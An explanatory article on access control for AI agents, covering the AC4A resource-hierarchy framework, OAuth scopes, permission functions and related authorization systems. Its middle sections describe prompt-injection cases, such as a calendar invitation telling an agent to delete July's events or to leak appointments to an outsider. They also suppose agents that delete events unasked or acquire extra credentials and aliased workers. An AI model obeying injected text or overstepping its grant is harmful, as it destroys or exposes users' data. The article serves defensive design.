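# Access control for AI agents based on resource hierarchies: working out the permissions an API call or web page requires

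## Why agents hold more access than a task needs

Access control determines who or what may perform which operations on which data in a computer system. An AI agent is software in which a large language model pursues a goal by operating other programs. It might search a mailbox, book a flight or edit a file, choosing each step based on the last. It reaches those programs through the same web pages that people use or through an API (application programming interface), the set of operations that a service opens to outside software. It usually has far more access than its current task needs. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) write that today's agent systems give an agent either the full capabilities of an API or none of them. They propose a framework of the same name, short for "Access Control for Agents", in which each application describes its resources as a hierarchy and supplies code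 that works out which permissions each call the agent makes requires. The call goes through only if the user has granted those permissions.

In a calendar example adapted from their paper, a user asks an agent to find a free slot in June 2026 and, after seeing what is free, asks it to add an event on 29 June. For this, the agent receives access to the whole calendar API, so it could also read, move, or delete the user's appointments in any year.

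### Access held and access required

The job takes two tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request containing an operation's name and arguments, and ordinary software then executes it. There is often an existing API behind the tool, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation. Each operation of the API has its own address, or endpoint. Google Calendar's endpoint for checking availability takes the start and end of the period to search, and its endpoint for adding an event requires a start and end time, according to Google's *Freebusy* and *Events* reference pages. So both calls include dates, with all of June for the availability check and 29 June for the new event.

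A permission pairs a resource with an action. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. AC4A adds the resource being accessed, so "read the events of June 2026" and "create events on 29 June 2026" are separate permissions. An agent's grant is the set of permissions it holds at a given moment.

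| | Actions | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds | see, create, change, delete, share | all |
| The availability call requires | read | June 2026 |
| The call that adds the event requires | create | 29 June 2026 |
| The task requires | read, and create | June 2026 for reading, 29 June for creating |

The task here needs only the permissions its two calls require, which makes working out those permissions look easier than it is. The user did not know that 29 June would be free until the first call returned. If the month had been full, the agent might have proposed moving another appointment, and the task would then have needed permission to change events as well. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, count this among the basic difficulties of the field: the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority to the agent, and permission for one way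 of reaching a goal may not cover another.

When an agent makes a call, the access check compares the permissions the call requires with those the agent holds, without considering the task. If an agent's task concerns only June but its grant covers the whole calendar, a call that deletes an event in July passes. Restricting the agent to June takes both a narrower grant and a check that can work out which month a call affects.

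Under the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A companion principle, complete mediation, requires an authority check on every access to every object. The course notes *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* describe complete mediation as the core of access control today. Giving an agent access to the whole calendar for two calls clearly violates least privilege. Whether it violates complete mediation is harder to judge, because the calendar does check each request, but only against a very coarse description of what the agent may do.

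### Tokens and scopes

That coarse description comes from OAuth, the standard that lets a user allow one program to act on data held by another. South calls its consent procedure the primary mechanism for delegating authority to agents that connect to consumer services such as e-mail. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of a successor to the 2012 version, begins with the practice that OAuth replaced, in which users gave an outside application their password. The application could then access everything, and the user could not limit how long it had access or to which data.

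OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a limited authorization and expires. In OAuth's terms, the user is the resource owner and the agent is the client. An authorization server obtains the user's consent and issues the token to the agent. The resource server, in this case the calendar, holds the data and answers requests that come with a valid token. One of the token's limits is its scope, a named bundle of operations. A client that only needs to read can request a read-only scope, and the resource server will refuse its attempts to update anything.

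OAuth defines no scopes, so each service decides how finely to divide access. Google's *CalendarScopes* page lists 17 for its calendar. Their descriptions distinguish viewing from editing, and calendars the user owns from others the user can access. None mentions a date, and none lets a program add events without also letting it change existing ones. Adding an event through the API requires at least one of four scopes. The broadest also allows the program to share and permanently delete calendars. Another covers only secondary calendars that the program creates, so it can't be used to add an event to the user's main calendar. The narrowest scope that can be used for this lets the program see, create, change and delete events on every calendar the user owns.

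"All-or-nothing" is therefore a little too strong for Google Calendar, which offers partial access, but each scope still covers a lot. A developer who follows Google's advice to choose the most narrowly focused scope possible still ends up with an agent that can delete any appointment in any year. The excess is what remains after striking the operations the plan uses from the list of those the scope allows. Outlook has a similarly broad permission called Calendars.ReadWrite. Microsoft describes the form meant for programs that run with no user signed in as permission to create, read, update and delete events in all calendars.

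Conventional software has had more access than it needs for years. Cronofy, a scheduling company, needs Google's full calendar scope for some operations, such as creating calendars, so Google's consent screen warns users that Cronofy will be able to delete their calendars permanently. Cronofy says it has no code that can delete a calendar. That is a reasonable answer as long as nobody steals the token, because a conventional program's code fixes the calls it can make. An agent, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, instead composes its sequence of calls at runtime from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. The model might therefore select any operation within the scope. A developer can leave out the agent's delete tool, but that blocks deletion for all dates, so the agent can't be allowed to delete in June but not in July.

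The timing of authorization makes the problem worse. In OAuth, the authorization server evaluates access policies only when it creates a token. Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the resource server then only has to validate the token, which saves a large distributed system a great deal of work. For an agent, it means that access is decided before anyone knows which calls will follow. A user who must decide this early will tend to grant broad access, and South concludes that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege. The system could instead ask the user again before each step, but South expects people who face thousands of such requests to approve them by reflex.

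The problem is worse for an agent that operates a browser. It works inside a page where the user has already signed in, so it sees whatever the user would see, including entries that have nothing to do with June. South notes that such agents bypass API-based authorization controls altogether.

### The path of one request

AC4A and related systems address this problem with an enforcement point, a component outside the model that intercepts each call and allows or blocks it. In the calendar example, the model responds to the user's request by writing a call to the availability endpoint for June 2026. Before the call reaches the calendar, the enforcement point runs a function supplied by the calendar application, which returns the required permission, in this case to read June 2026. If the grant covers that permission, the call continues to the calendar service, which returns the free times.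 Otherwise the agent receives an error message describing the missing access, which it can ask the user to grant.

Sharma and Grossman ran a prototype through this sequence. AC4A blocked the June call before the user had granted any access, and allowed it once the user granted read access to June. It then blocked a request for July, because the grant covered only June, and an attempt to add an event on 29 June, because the grant covered reading but not creating. The demonstration shows that the check can distinguish months and actions on these calls. Because the researchers deliberately provoked the forbidden requests, it doesn't show how often an agent left to itself would overreach.

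In this arrangement the OAuth token can stay as broad as before, because the enforcement point narrows the agent's access. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the enforcement point. An agent that holds the token could send requests straight to the calendar and skip the finer check. Some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey prevent this by keeping the service's credentials with an intermediary.

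Telling the model in its instructions to touch nothing outside June would be simpler, but a language model receives its instructions and its data as one body of text. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in data that the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. Calendars are an easy place to put such text, because outsiders can send invitations and an event's description field holds free text. If the description of an invitation for 12 June contained an order to clear July, an agent looking for a free slot could read it and start deleting July's events.

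In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources and treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorization as well as a flaw in models. The attacker has no rights over the calendar, but the injected text can get the agent to use its own. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the model cannot be treated as a trusted decision-maker and that something else must evaluate the actions it proposes. An enforcement point suits this role because its decision depends on the endpoint, the arguments and the grant, not on the wording of the invitation. If the injected text leads the model to call the delete endpoint for July, the call fails for lack of permission.

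### What the design takes on trust

A threat model states which parties a security design treats as possibly hostile and which it trusts. AC4A treats the agent and its underlying model as untrusted. This matters even when the agent isn't malicious. Sharma and Grossman imagine a user who asks an agent to find room in her calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. The enforcement point handles this misreading exactly as it handles an attack, because both produce the same call.

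The design relies on three other parties. The enforcement point must work correctly. The application must accurately report which resources each endpoint touches. For example, if a call deletes the entries for a certain date, the calendar must classify it as requiring write permission for that date. Whoever grants permissions must grant the right ones. In the example this is the user, but in a company it might be a supervisor or the legal department. The agent cannot change the grant unless the user allows it to.

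These are substantial assumptions, and the check does not catch a mistake by a trusted party. Sharma and Grossman give a mild example in which an agent is allowed to read this week's calendar events but not next week's, and the calendar marks some of this week's events as "weekly". The agent can then infer part of next week's schedule, even though each of its calls stayed within what it was granted. They leave open whether this is a fault in the application's mapping, and say that enforcement cannot settle the question.

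### Harm within the grant

Access control limits an agent to the actions it has been granted, but does not affect which of those actions it takes. An agent with exactly the right permissions can still put the event at the wrong hour on 29 June. The check also does not prevent prompt injection. It blocks only the effects of an injection that fall outside the grant, and the effects within the grant can be serious.

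Suppose the user has granted only what the task requires, which is permission to read events in June and create them on 29 June. Google's call for adding an event also accepts a description and a list of guests' e-mail addresses, and it can notify every guest. An injected instruction could have the agent copy the user's June appointments into the new event's description and invite an outsider. Both steps are within the grant, because AC4A's calendar application derives the required permission from the event's start time and duration, regardless of the guest list. With a narrower grant that covered only free and busy times, the agent would have had no appointment details to copy and would never have received the text of the malicious invitation.

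Information-flow control addresses the same danger by tracking data. Sharma and Grossman describe two such systems. CaMeL combines two language models with tracking of untrusted data, so that this data cannot redirect the agent's sequence of operations. FIDES attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to everything the agent processes. With such labels, the June appointments would remain marked as confidential inside the new event's description, and a rule about who may receive them could stop the invitation. Zhou and Zhang regard information-flow control and access control as complementary, because access to a document need not include authority to share it. A grant without write permission would prevent an agent that has misread an honest request from deleting appointments to make room for a meeting, which tracking data alone would not do.

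## Describing resources as a hierarchy

An enforcement point can compare a call with a grant only if both describe resources in the same terms. In AC4A, each application supplies those terms as a resource type tree, a hierarchy of the kinds of resource it holds. The calendar's tree has Year at the top, Month below it, and Day below Month. A parent includes everything its children include, so the events of 2026 include those of June 2026, which include those of 29 June.

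### Types, values and wildcards

Each path down from the top of the tree defines a type of resource. Sharma and Grossman separate the nodes in a path with double colons, so the calendar has three types: `Year`, `Year::Month` and `Year::Month::Day`. Adding a value at each node gives a resource specification, which stands for a set of actual resources. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June)` stands for every event in June 2026. A question mark in place of a value is a wildcard for all possible values at that node. The following specifications come from their paper.

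| Specification | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` | the events of 15 October 2026 |
| `Year(?)::Month(January)` | the events of January, in every year |
| `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` | the events on the 15th of every month in 2026 |
| `Directory(/)::Directory(home)::Directory(user)::File(report.txt)` | the file report.txt in the directory user, inside home |
| `Directory(/)::Directory(home)::Directory(?)::File(report.txt)` | every file named report.txt in a directory immediately inside home |
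| `CreditCard(?)::Transaction(?)::Recent(5)` | the last five transactions, across all credit cards |

A calendar specification without a wildcard selects one branch of the tree. `Year(?)::Month(January)` has a wildcard for the year, so it selects January from every year's branch.

The tree in the file examples is recursive. Directories can contain directories to any depth, so the Directory node can repeat and the tree is infinite. Each specification is still a path of fixed length, so a wildcard stands for exactly one level. The fifth specification in the table, for example, includes `/home/ana/report.txt` but not `/home/ana/docs/report.txt`. Covering files named `report.txt` at every depth would take a separate specification for each depth. Granting access to all of `home` would be shorter, but it would also allow access to every other file in it.

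AC4A doesn't interpret the values. It would accept a permission for `Month(Marchuary)`, an example from the paper, but this is harmless because no call is likely to require that permission. If a user mistypes "June", the agent stays blocked, which is safer than giving it access the user didn't intend.

A permission also needs an action. Each application defines its own actions, and most will probably have read, write and create. By the paper's convention, read covers anything that makes a resource visible without changing it, write covers changing and deleting, and create covers only adding something new. Google's calendar scopes have no equivalent of create. Because write covers both changing and deleting, an agent with permission to move a meeting can also delete it, unless the calendar's developer makes deletion a separate action.

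Unlike resources, actions have no hierarchy. AC4A assumes that actions don't overlap and checks each one separately. Permission to write June's events doesn't include permission to read them, so a user who wants an agent to read and rearrange them has to grant both.

### Several trees for the same data

An application can describe the same data with more than one tree. The paper's second calendar tree has a single node, Interval, whose values are pairs of Unix timestamps. These timestamps count seconds from the start of 1970, so `Interval(1696809600-1696896000)` covers the 24 hours of 9 October 2023 in Coordinated Universal Time.

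Which tree is more convenient depends on the task. Access to the week from Monday 29 June to Sunday 5 July 2026 takes one permission in the interval tree but seven daily permissions in the date tree, because the week crosses a month boundary. Access to every January takes one permission in the date tree but a separate one for each year in the interval tree.

In Sharma and Grossman's credit card tree, a user can grant access below Transaction by year and month or to the most recent transactions. These two branches overlap, because the last five purchases may all date from January. Unlike a month, `Recent(5)` drops its oldest purchase whenever a new one is made, so the same permission shows the agent different transactions over time.

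The wildcard adds an ambiguity here. As defined, `CreditCard(?)` combines the results for every card, which would give the last five transactions on each, or up to fifteen for someone with three cards. The paper's description, "the last 5 transactions across all credit cards", could equally mean five in total. The application's developer has to choose one reading and show it to the user.

Overlap between branches of the hierarchy can block an agent from data it is already allowed to see. Suppose the agent may read all transactions of January 2026 and makes a call that requires the last five transactions, all of which are from that month. AC4A allows the call only if the application's code for subtracting granted permissions from required ones accounts for the overlap. Sharma and Grossman also permit a cautious version of that code, which treats the two branches as incomparable, so AC4A refuses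 the call.

Overlap also makes access harder to withdraw. If the user grants both permissions and later removes the one for January, the agent can still read January's transactions through `Recent(5)`. The same thing happens within a single tree. If a user grants October and then the whole year, the agent keeps its access to October when either permission is removed. The paper leaves users to manage such overlaps.

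Google Drive once had a similar problem with files that sat in several folders at once. Google announced that from 30 September 2020 users could no longer place an item in more than one folder. It then replaced the extra locations with shortcuts, and Google (2021) cited confusion about files with multiple parent folders as one reason. The case is only an analogy, because Drive's users were people sharing files with one another, but it suggests that a developer should have a good reason for offering a second route to the same data.

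Even in the date tree, branches can overlap. Sharma and Grossman expect different months to contain different events, but AC4A doesn't enforce this. A party that runs past midnight on 30 June belongs to both June and July, and the calendar's developer must decide whether permission for June is enough to read it.

### When a parent permission covers every child

In AC4A, a permission on a parent always covers its children, so one permission to read `Year(2026)` replaces twelve monthly permissions or 365 daily ones.

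The rule has no exceptions, and AC4A has no permission that takes access away. To let an agent read all of 2026 except 12 June, a user would therefore need to grant 40 permissions, one for each of the other eleven months and one for each of the other 29 days in June.

Inheritance also applies to data that didn't exist when the user gave permission. In the paper's example, a calendar starts to manage working hours and adds a WorkingHours node below Day. Any existing permission that covers a day then covers its working hours too. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage, because an application can grow without breaking existing permissions.

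The same feature can widen a user's grant without anyone asking the user. An agent that was given permission to read June so that it could find a free slot can now also read the user's working hours for each day of the month. If it has write permission, it may be able to change them. The harm here is slight, and working hours might even help the agent find a better slot, but a new node containing transcripts of each day's meetings would be more harmful. The developer could put the transcripts in a separate tree, where old grants would not reach them, but calls that return transcripts along with events would then fail until the user granted more permissions.

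AC4A's trees draw on the Unix file hierarchy, but directory permissions work differently. In AC4A, permission to read either a directory or a file inside it is enough to read the file. In Unix, a program needs permissions on both. To open `/home/user/report.txt`, it needs search permission on each directory in the path (the root, `home` and `user`), according to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. The file also has its own permission bits, which are set separately for its owner, its group and everyone else. A program with full permissions on `user` may therefore still be unable to read the report, and a program that lacks search permission on a directory in the path can't read it even if the file's own bits allow everyone to.

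*Highlights from ‘The Bell System Technical Journal’ 1978 The Unix Operating System* explains that Unix also allows one file to appear in several directories under different names, and that all of these links have equal status. Because the permission bits belong to the file, they are the same whichever link a program follows. An AC4A permission names a path, so an application with such links would have to recognise when two paths lead to the same file.

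Google Drive has moved from something like the Unix arrangement to something close to AC4A's. Previously, a person with access to a shared folder could lack access to a file in it. This made it difficult to know who had access within the hierarchy, according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*. Under the new rule, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything below it. Google (2025) set February 2026 as the date for enforcing the change on outside software. Google has finished converting the older restricted items, according to the University of Michigan's *Migration update for legacy restricted access files in Google Drive*.

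Google kept one exception, which lets an owner mark a folder as "limited access" so that only people added directly to it can open it. Others with access to the parent folder still see its name. Owners can't limit a single file this way and have to put it in its own limited-access folder. Google's experience with Drive supports inheritance as the default, since people could not keep track of the alternative. It also suggests that users need some way to block inheritance for a branch, which AC4A does not yet offer.

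### Cloud hierarchies

Cloud providers have used hierarchies like these for years. In Google Cloud, a company's organization is at the top, with folders, projects and individual resources such as virtual machines below it. Administrators can attach a policy at any level to give a person or group a role, which is a named bundle of permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, the policy in force for a resource is the union of its own policy and the one it inherits from the level above. If Kalani is an Editor of a project and Nur is a Publisher for one message topic in it, both roles apply to that topic. If someone's role on a project lets them administer its virtual machines, a policy on one machine can't take that access away.

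This is AC4A's inheritance rule, except that it also specifies who has each permission. An AC4A tree describes only resources, so it can't show that Kalani and Nur have different rights to the same topic. Google Cloud's basic roles are also nested, so an Owner has all the permissions of an Editor, who has all those of a Viewer. In AC4A, no action includes another.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses its hierarchy to cap access. A company groups its accounts into organizational units and attaches service control policies to the root, the units and the accounts. According to AWS's *SCP evaluation*, an account can use a service only if a policy allows it at every level from the root down to the account, and a denial at any level overrides permissions at the others. If the root denies access to S3, Amazon's storage service, a unit below cannot restore it. With a similar rule for calendars, a company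 could stop agents from deleting past appointments, whatever permissions individual employees later granted. In AC4A, by contrast, adding a permission can only widen an agent's access.

AWS also addresses the WorkingHours problem. Its default policy allows every service, including those Amazon launches later. An administrator can replace it with a list of allowed services, which blocks new ones until someone adds them.

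### Relation graphs and tasks

Access often depends on relationships unrelated to a resource's place in a hierarchy. For instance, a meeting's guests might be allowed to read its notes, while other people with access to the calendar are not. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores and checks such relationships for Google services including Calendar and Drive.

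Zanzibar stores each relationship as a tuple of an object, a relation and a user. The tuple `doc:budget#viewer@10` means that user 10 is a viewer of the document "budget". The user can also be a group, which may contain other groups. Another tuple can record which folder is the document's parent, and a rule can then make every viewer of that folder a viewer of the document. Rules can combine sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion, so an application could give access to everyone who can view a folder except contractors.

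The tuples form a graph, and a check searches it for a path from the user to the object. The path may run through a long chain of nested groups, but checks can still be fast. Pang and colleagues report that Zanzibar answers more than 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, applies a similar model to agents. In its *Authorization for Agents*, an agent's task starts with no permissions and receives only what it needs. The developer of a project management program, for example, adds "task" alongside "user" as a kind of principal (a party that can hold permissions). If a user asks an agent to update one project's tickets, the program stores a tuple giving that task write access to the project. The task can then read and edit the project and all its tickets. For a smaller job, the program can grant access to a single ticket.

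For each operation, the program then checks whether both the user and the task have access to the ticket. It can also link each task to a particular agent and refuse any other agent that tries to use it. The program deletes the task's tuples when the task ends. AC4A doesn't tie permissions to tasks, so an agent given permission to read June to schedule one meeting would still have it for whatever the user asked it to do next.

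Many agents work in services whose data model the developer doesn't control, such as the messaging service Slack. For these services, OpenFGA suggests a small hierarchy in which a tool is the parent and its possible targets are the children. One task might be allowed to send messages to any channel, and another to only one channel.

Inheritance in OpenFGA is optional. To make editors of a folder editors of its documents too, the developer has to define a parent relationship between the two and then extend the editor relation across it. A developer who adds a new kind of object, such as working hours, has to decide whether existing permissions should apply to it. In AC4A, this is determined automatically by where the developer places the node in the tree.

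### Conditions on attributes

A tree is poorly suited to rules about amounts. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that may check out at an online shop only when the total is below 200 USD. In the current version of AC4A, they write, the shop would need separate nodes for checkout and for checkout under 200 USD. A user who wanted a limit of 150 USD would have to wait for the developer to add another node.

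An application might get round this by comparing ranges of money the way it compares periods of time in the interval tree, with a node whose value is an amount. But each developer would have to write that comparison, and Sharma and Grossman plan to add conditions to permissions instead.

Attribute-based access control already grants access based on conditions about the user, the resource and the circumstances of the request. One example is Cedar, a policy language that AWS uses in AgentCore, its platform for agents. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* divides a policy into an effect (permit or forbid), a scope that names the user, action and resource, and a condition. One policy from AWS lets a user named "refund-agent" process refunds of less than $500, a limit that can be changed by editing one number.

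Such a policy describes resources much less precisely than a tree does. When an agent calls the refund tool, AWS treats the tool as the action and the gateway in front of it as the resource. The order number and the amount are arguments, which the condition can inspect. In a calendar, the date would also be an argument. A rule limiting an agent to June would have to check the date in each tool's input, and the tools for moving and deleting events may format it differently. In AC4A, the user grants write permission for June once, and it applies to both moving and deleting events.

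## Working out which permissions a call requires

For one permission to write June's events to cover both moving and deleting them, the system must identify which calls move or delete an event in June. AC4A does this with a permission function, which each application supplies for its API. The function takes an endpoint's name and the arguments of one call, and returns a finite set of permissions that suffice for that call.

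### From a call to a set of permissions

The examples below come from Sharma and Grossman's paper. Two involve a tic-tac-toe program they built as a demonstration, in which the protected resource is the history of past games.

| Call | Required permissions |
|---|---|
| `get_calendar_events`, 1 to 31 January 2024 | read `Year(2024)::Month(January)` |
| `read_file`, path `/home/user/docs/report.txt` | read `Directory(home)::Directory(user)::Directory(docs)::File(report.txt)` |
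| `get_games`, no arguments | read `GameId(?)` |
| `delete_game`, game 45 | write `GameId(45)` |
| booking flight DL 1847 | create `Flight(DL 1847)` |

Deleting game 45 requires permission for only that game, because its number is in the call. Listing the games takes no arguments, so the function cannot narrow the requirement, and the agent needs permission to read all of them. The dates in the first row span exactly one month, so the function returns the month instead of 31 separate days.

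The developer decides how precise the function is. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a call that reads events from 1 January to 15 February 2026. A function that works in days returns those 46 days, while one that works in months returns all 59 days of January and February. Both functions are safe, because neither lets the agent read a day that the user hasn't granted.

With the monthly version, though, the user has to grant more access than the call needs. If the user grants exactly the 46 days, AC4A blocks the call, because the function requires the whole of February. The user also has to grant 16 to 28 February, 13 days that the call never reads. The agent can then read those days in a later call.

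The smallest grant that works therefore depends on the function's granularity. If the function never returns anything smaller than a month, the tree's Day nodes are useless to someone who wants to grant less than a month. More precise functions return longer lists of permissions, but a careful developer can shorten them. For this call, the function could return January as a month and the first half of February as 15 days, which makes 16 permissions instead of 46, or it could return a single permission if it used the interval tree.

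### Errors in the function

AC4A has no independent way to check which data an endpoint accesses. Suppose the function for the call above returned only January. A user who had granted access only to January would unknowingly let the agent read two weeks of February. AC4A's log records which permissions allowed each access, so it would show an ordinary use of the January permission.

Users usually notice when a function requires too much permission, because the agent gets stuck. When it requires too little, the agent keeps working, so developers have to look for these errors deliberately. For example, they could call each endpoint on a test calendar and compare the dates of the events it returns with the permissions the function reported.

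A call for 30 June to 2 July 2026 would be a good test of the paper's sample calendar function, because the period starts and ends in different branches of the date tree. The function compares the start and end level by level, beginning with the year, and returns a single path made from the start time's values. But the smallest single path that contains all three days is the one for the whole of 2026.

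| The function returns | Days the user must grant | Days read without permission |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June, 1 July and 2 July | 3 | none |
| June and July | 61 | none |
| the year 2026 | 365 | none |
| June only | 30 | 1 and 2 July |

A function that builds one path this way requires permission for the whole year if it stops before adding the level at which the start and end differ. If it stops just after adding that level, it requires permission only for June, and the agent reads two days of July without permission. Anyone adapting the sample should therefore test it with a call like this first. AC4A lets a function return several permissions, so a developer can avoid both problems by returning a separate permission for each of the three days.

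A 30-day period that starts at midnight on 1 June ends at midnight on 1 July. A function that counts that last instant as part of the period will treat a request for June as also covering July.

Endpoints that the function doesn't handle are another source of error. A calendar's developer might add an endpoint and forget to update the function. Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for calls to such endpoints, so that AC4A blocks them unless the agent already has wide access. If the function returned an empty set instead, AC4A would allow the call, because it refuses a call only when a required action is not fully covered.

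The tic-tac-toe function follows the cautious approach for resources but not for actions. If a call to an unfamiliar endpoint contains no game number, the function requires permission for all games. But it chooses the action by checking whether the endpoint's name contains "delete", and treats every other endpoint as a read. If the developer later added an endpoint called `clear_history`, an agent with permission to read the games could erase them all.

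The sample calendar function also infers actions from endpoint names. It classes a call as a create action if the name contains "reserve", "create" or "add", and as a write if it contains "update", "edit" or "modify". It treats all other calls as reads. "Delete" isn't on either list, so a call to `delete_event` would apparently require only read permission, although the paper's convention classes deletion as a write. An agent with read-only access to June's events could then delete them all. The gap doesn't affect the endpoints Sharma and Grossman describe in their calendar demonstration, which are for reading, checking availability and making reservations.

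The sample also matches these words inside other words, so an endpoint called `get_reserved_times` would match "reserve" and require create permission. AC4A would then block an agent that can only read the calendar, while an agent that can only add events could see when the user was busy. A developer can prevent such mistakes by listing every endpoint with its action and requiring the broadest permissions for any endpoint not on the list.

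The function and the grant must also use the same names for resources. The sample function writes months as words, but an example in Sharma and Grossman's public code repository grants access to `Month(6)`. An application that combined the two would refuse a legitimate request for June, unless its comparison code treated "6" and "June" as the same month. This error at least blocks the agent instead of giving it extra access.

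Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these mappings the biggest practical limitation of AC4A. They want tools that check the mappings for errors, but have not yet built any.

### What the arguments do not reveal

Even a correct function receives only the endpoint and the arguments, which don't always show which resources a call will access. For example, a call that deletes an event by its identifier contains no date, so the function can't determine whether the call affects June. The sample calendar function couldn't process this call, because it begins by reading a start time from the arguments.

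The function could look the event up first, but it would then need its own access to the calendar, and someone might move the event between the lookup and the deletion. Or it could require permission to write every year's events, which is safe but would prevent an agent with write permission for only one year from deleting events in that year. Moving an event raises a similar difficulty, because the call may contain only the new date but also removes the event from the old one. The function should therefore require write permission for both dates.

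Searches are harder still, because nobody knows what they will return until they have run. If an agent searches the calendar for "dentist", the results could come from any year, so the safe requirement is permission to read the whole calendar. In Sharma and Grossman's demonstration with the travel site Expedia, searching for flights requires permission to read flight data, and the user grants it for all flights. Such broad access is reasonable for flights on public sale, but less so for a private calendar or mailbox. A developer could make a date range compulsory in every search, so that the function could limit the required permission to those dates.

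The "weekly" labels that let an agent infer later events are harder to handle, because the function can't determine before the call whether any of this week's events repeat. If it always required permission for all later weeks, no user could grant access to only one week. Leaving the label out of the results would be simpler, but that requires changing the endpoint.

Some calls can give an agent new permissions. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that asks a cloud provider to create a virtual machine. The machine runs under an identity with its own permissions, which the agent may be able to use once it controls the machine. The same authorized call can produce a machine that may read only the task's data or one with much broader permissions, and the order, payment and delivery receipt can be identical either way. They prove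 that a monitor limited to such records cannot reliably decide whether the agent should use what it has received, because identical records may require opposite decisions.

The arguments do help determine the required permissions when the caller chooses the identity. AWS separates permission to launch a machine from permission to pass a role to it, and Google Cloud requires permission to impersonate any service identity that the caller attaches. A permission function could likewise return two permissions, one to create the machine and one to use the role named in the call. When the provider assigns a default identity, however, the arguments do not include it.

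Zhu and Wang therefore add a second decision after the call. A broker between the agent and the provider quarantines the new resource, checks authenticated provider records to see what the resource can do, and compares this with the task's limits. If the resource passes, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, and never holds the credentials. In one of their examples, a task allows the agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. The payment passes every check, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential, so the broker should withhold the machine.

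Their limits can also cover resources that cost nothing. For instance, an agent might sign up for four free workers under four aliases when the task allows only one. A spending limit would not stop this, and a permission function that examined each sign-up separately might not either.

In tests, Zhu and Wang's reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller trial with Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, none of 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases to check that the software follows its own rules. The results don't show how often real cloud calls return more authority than a task needs. The method depends on every use of the new resource passing through the broker.

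### Published permission tables

Some services publish tables that list the scopes or permissions that authorize each operation, and a developer can start from these tables when writing a permission function. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) describes the tables from Google and Microsoft.

Google publishes a machine-readable discovery document for each of its APIs. The document lists the API's scopes and, for each method (Google's word for an operation), the scopes that authorize it. When a method has several scopes, a token needs only one of them, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. For example, any one of four scopes lets a program add a calendar event. Almost half of the 23,852 methods Xu examined have more than one scope, and one has 73.

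Microsoft Graph, the API for data in services such as Outlook and Teams, has one file that links 919 permissions to endpoints. The file distinguishes between programs acting for a user with a work account, for a user with a personal account, and on their own. For each of these modes, Microsoft uses a "least" annotation to mark the permission it recommends as the least privileged for an endpoint. Developers can look up this recommendation, whereas Google's documents only list alternatives.

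The Microsoft file cannot show that an operation needs two permissions together, and Xu treats each listed permission as sufficient by itself. If that is wrong for some endpoint, a program that relied on the file would request too little access and the service would refuse its call, which is inconvenient but safe. The same mistake in an AC4A permission function would be more serious, because AC4A would allow the call with one permission missing, and the service would carry it out if the OAuth token behind AC4A was broad.

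Neither table's entries depend on a call's arguments. The entry for adding an event is the same for 29 June as for any other day, so a permission function cannot use the tables to work out which resource a call affects, but it could use them to help choose the action. If a read-only scope is enough to authorize an operation, the operation is presumably a read, and the scope is better evidence of this than a word in the endpoint's name. The HTTP method, such as GET or POST, is less reliable. Xu points out that Google uses POST for some read-only calls because they have to send a request body.

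Many other services describe their APIs in OpenAPI, a standard format that has a security field for each operation, but this field rarely shows which permissions the operation requires. Xu generated 1,500 tasks from 1,263 OpenAPI descriptions in the APIs.guru collection and found that the field mostly specifies how a caller authenticates. For example, the entry might list an API key and an OAuth token as alternatives, and be the same for reading a record as for deleting it. Both methods give access to the same operations, so the choice between them doesn't indicate how much access the call needs.

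The format lets developers list OAuth scopes in the security field, so some descriptions will be more useful. For the rest, somebody who understands the API has to write the mapping. Sharma and Grossman expect the application's developer to do this, and leave open whether mappings could instead be learned automatically or crowdsourced.

### Permissions named in responses

A program can also learn from the service's response which permissions a call requires. GitHub (2023) introduced a response header, `x-accepted-github-permissions`, that lists the permissions an endpoint requires. According to GitHub's documentation, commas separate permissions that are all required, and semicolons separate alternative sets.

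The header for the endpoint "List project collaborators" contains `repository_projects=write; organization_projects=admin`, so a program needs either write permission for the repository's projects or administrator permission for the organization's. A function that guessed actions from names would probably treat "list" as a read and wrongly require only read permission.

An older pair of headers lists the scopes a token has and the scopes a call accepts. In an example from GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, a user's profile is successfully requested with a token that has the scopes `repo` and `user`, but GitHub checks only for `user`. By recording these headers over many calls, a developer could find scopes that an agent has but never needs. The headers would not show which repositories the agent needed, though.

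The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has a procedure for requesting more scopes after a refusal. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the procedure applies to servers reached over HTTP. If a token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server should respond with the status code 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, which the OAuth standard RFC 6750 defines. The response should list every scope the operation requires, because otherwise the user might have to go through several rounds of authorization for one call.

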